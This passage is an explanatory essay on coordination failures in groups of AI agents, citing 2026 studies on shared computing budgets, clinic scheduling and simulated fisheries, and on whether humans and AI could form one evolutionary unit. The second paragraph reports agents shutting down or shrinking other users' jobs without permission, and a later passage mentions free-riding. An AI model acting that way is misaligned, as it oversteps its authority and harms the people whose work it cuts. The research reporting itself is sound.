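Groups can fail even if nobody is trying to take advantage. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one AI agent serving several people with a team of agents, one for each person. They used 77 scenarios in four settings, including a clinic's calendar and an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. The users had different goals, but sensible compromises were available.

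The single agent did better in every setting. With the computing budget, a team of agents using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while one agent serving everybody achieved 64 per cent. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7 per cent. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents from some other developers shut down or shrank their neighbours' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run.

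Some simple arrangements helped a great deal. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once they had a leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first. At the clinic, clear rules about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 70 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. These failures seem to come less from greed than from nobody taking responsibility, which institutions can fix more easily than a conflict of interest.

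Similar agents can also fail to coordinate because they make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. One model's groups completed 6.0 on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number and fell to about 5.1 when all nine received the same number. The agents needed something to make them choose differently. A thousand copies of one AI might likewise all want a stable climate but neglect the same necessary job for the same reason.

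### What a simulated fishery can show

An agent in GovSim loses nothing when the fish run out. It tries to catch fish and survive because researchers instruct it to, and a different prompt would give it different goals. These experiments can therefore show how well agents share, whether they keep agreements, and which rules help them, but not whether AI systems have any interest in the real climate.

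The skills and habits models show in these games may carry over to real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links how models play such games to how well teams of them do scientific work, and warns that models that free-ride in games may do so elsewhere. Testing models' interests would require a different experiment. Researchers could give agents many unrelated tasks, leave hardware and weather out of the instructions, and see whether the agents reliably give something up to protect the computers they run on. Even agents that did so might be protecting only their own computers, which would be a private benefit rather than a public good.

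### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary unit?

Free-riding would be much less of a problem if humans and AI could only succeed or fail together. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing dependence between humans and AI could produce something like this. Mitochondria, for example, were once separate organisms but now reproduce only with the cells that contain them, so they generally do well when those cells do well.

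The important condition is what Rainey (2025), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, calls "a shared reproductive fate"; being useful to each other is not enough. According to a later paper by Rainey, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, combinations of humans and AI would have to differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on how they are organised, so that selection acted on each combination as a whole. Rainey doesn't predict that this will happen.

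Humans and AI don't meet that condition today. Parents don't pass on a personal AI to their children along with their genes, and a successful model spreads to millions of households whether or not any one family does well. Companies come closer, because a firm that uses AI well can grow and others can copy its methods. But selection among firms favors whatever makes a firm succeed, which may include replacing its staff.

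A merger might not be good for people either. Rainey says in a press release on the German science news service idw that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy", although they led to more complex and stable forms. In a combined unit, selection would favour human traits that served the whole, and those might not be the traits people value.

Merging humans and AI would not protect the climate by itself. If they formed ten combined units instead of one, the humans and AI in each unit would have a shared interest in its success, but each unit would still pay the full cost of cutting its emissions and share the benefit with the other nine.
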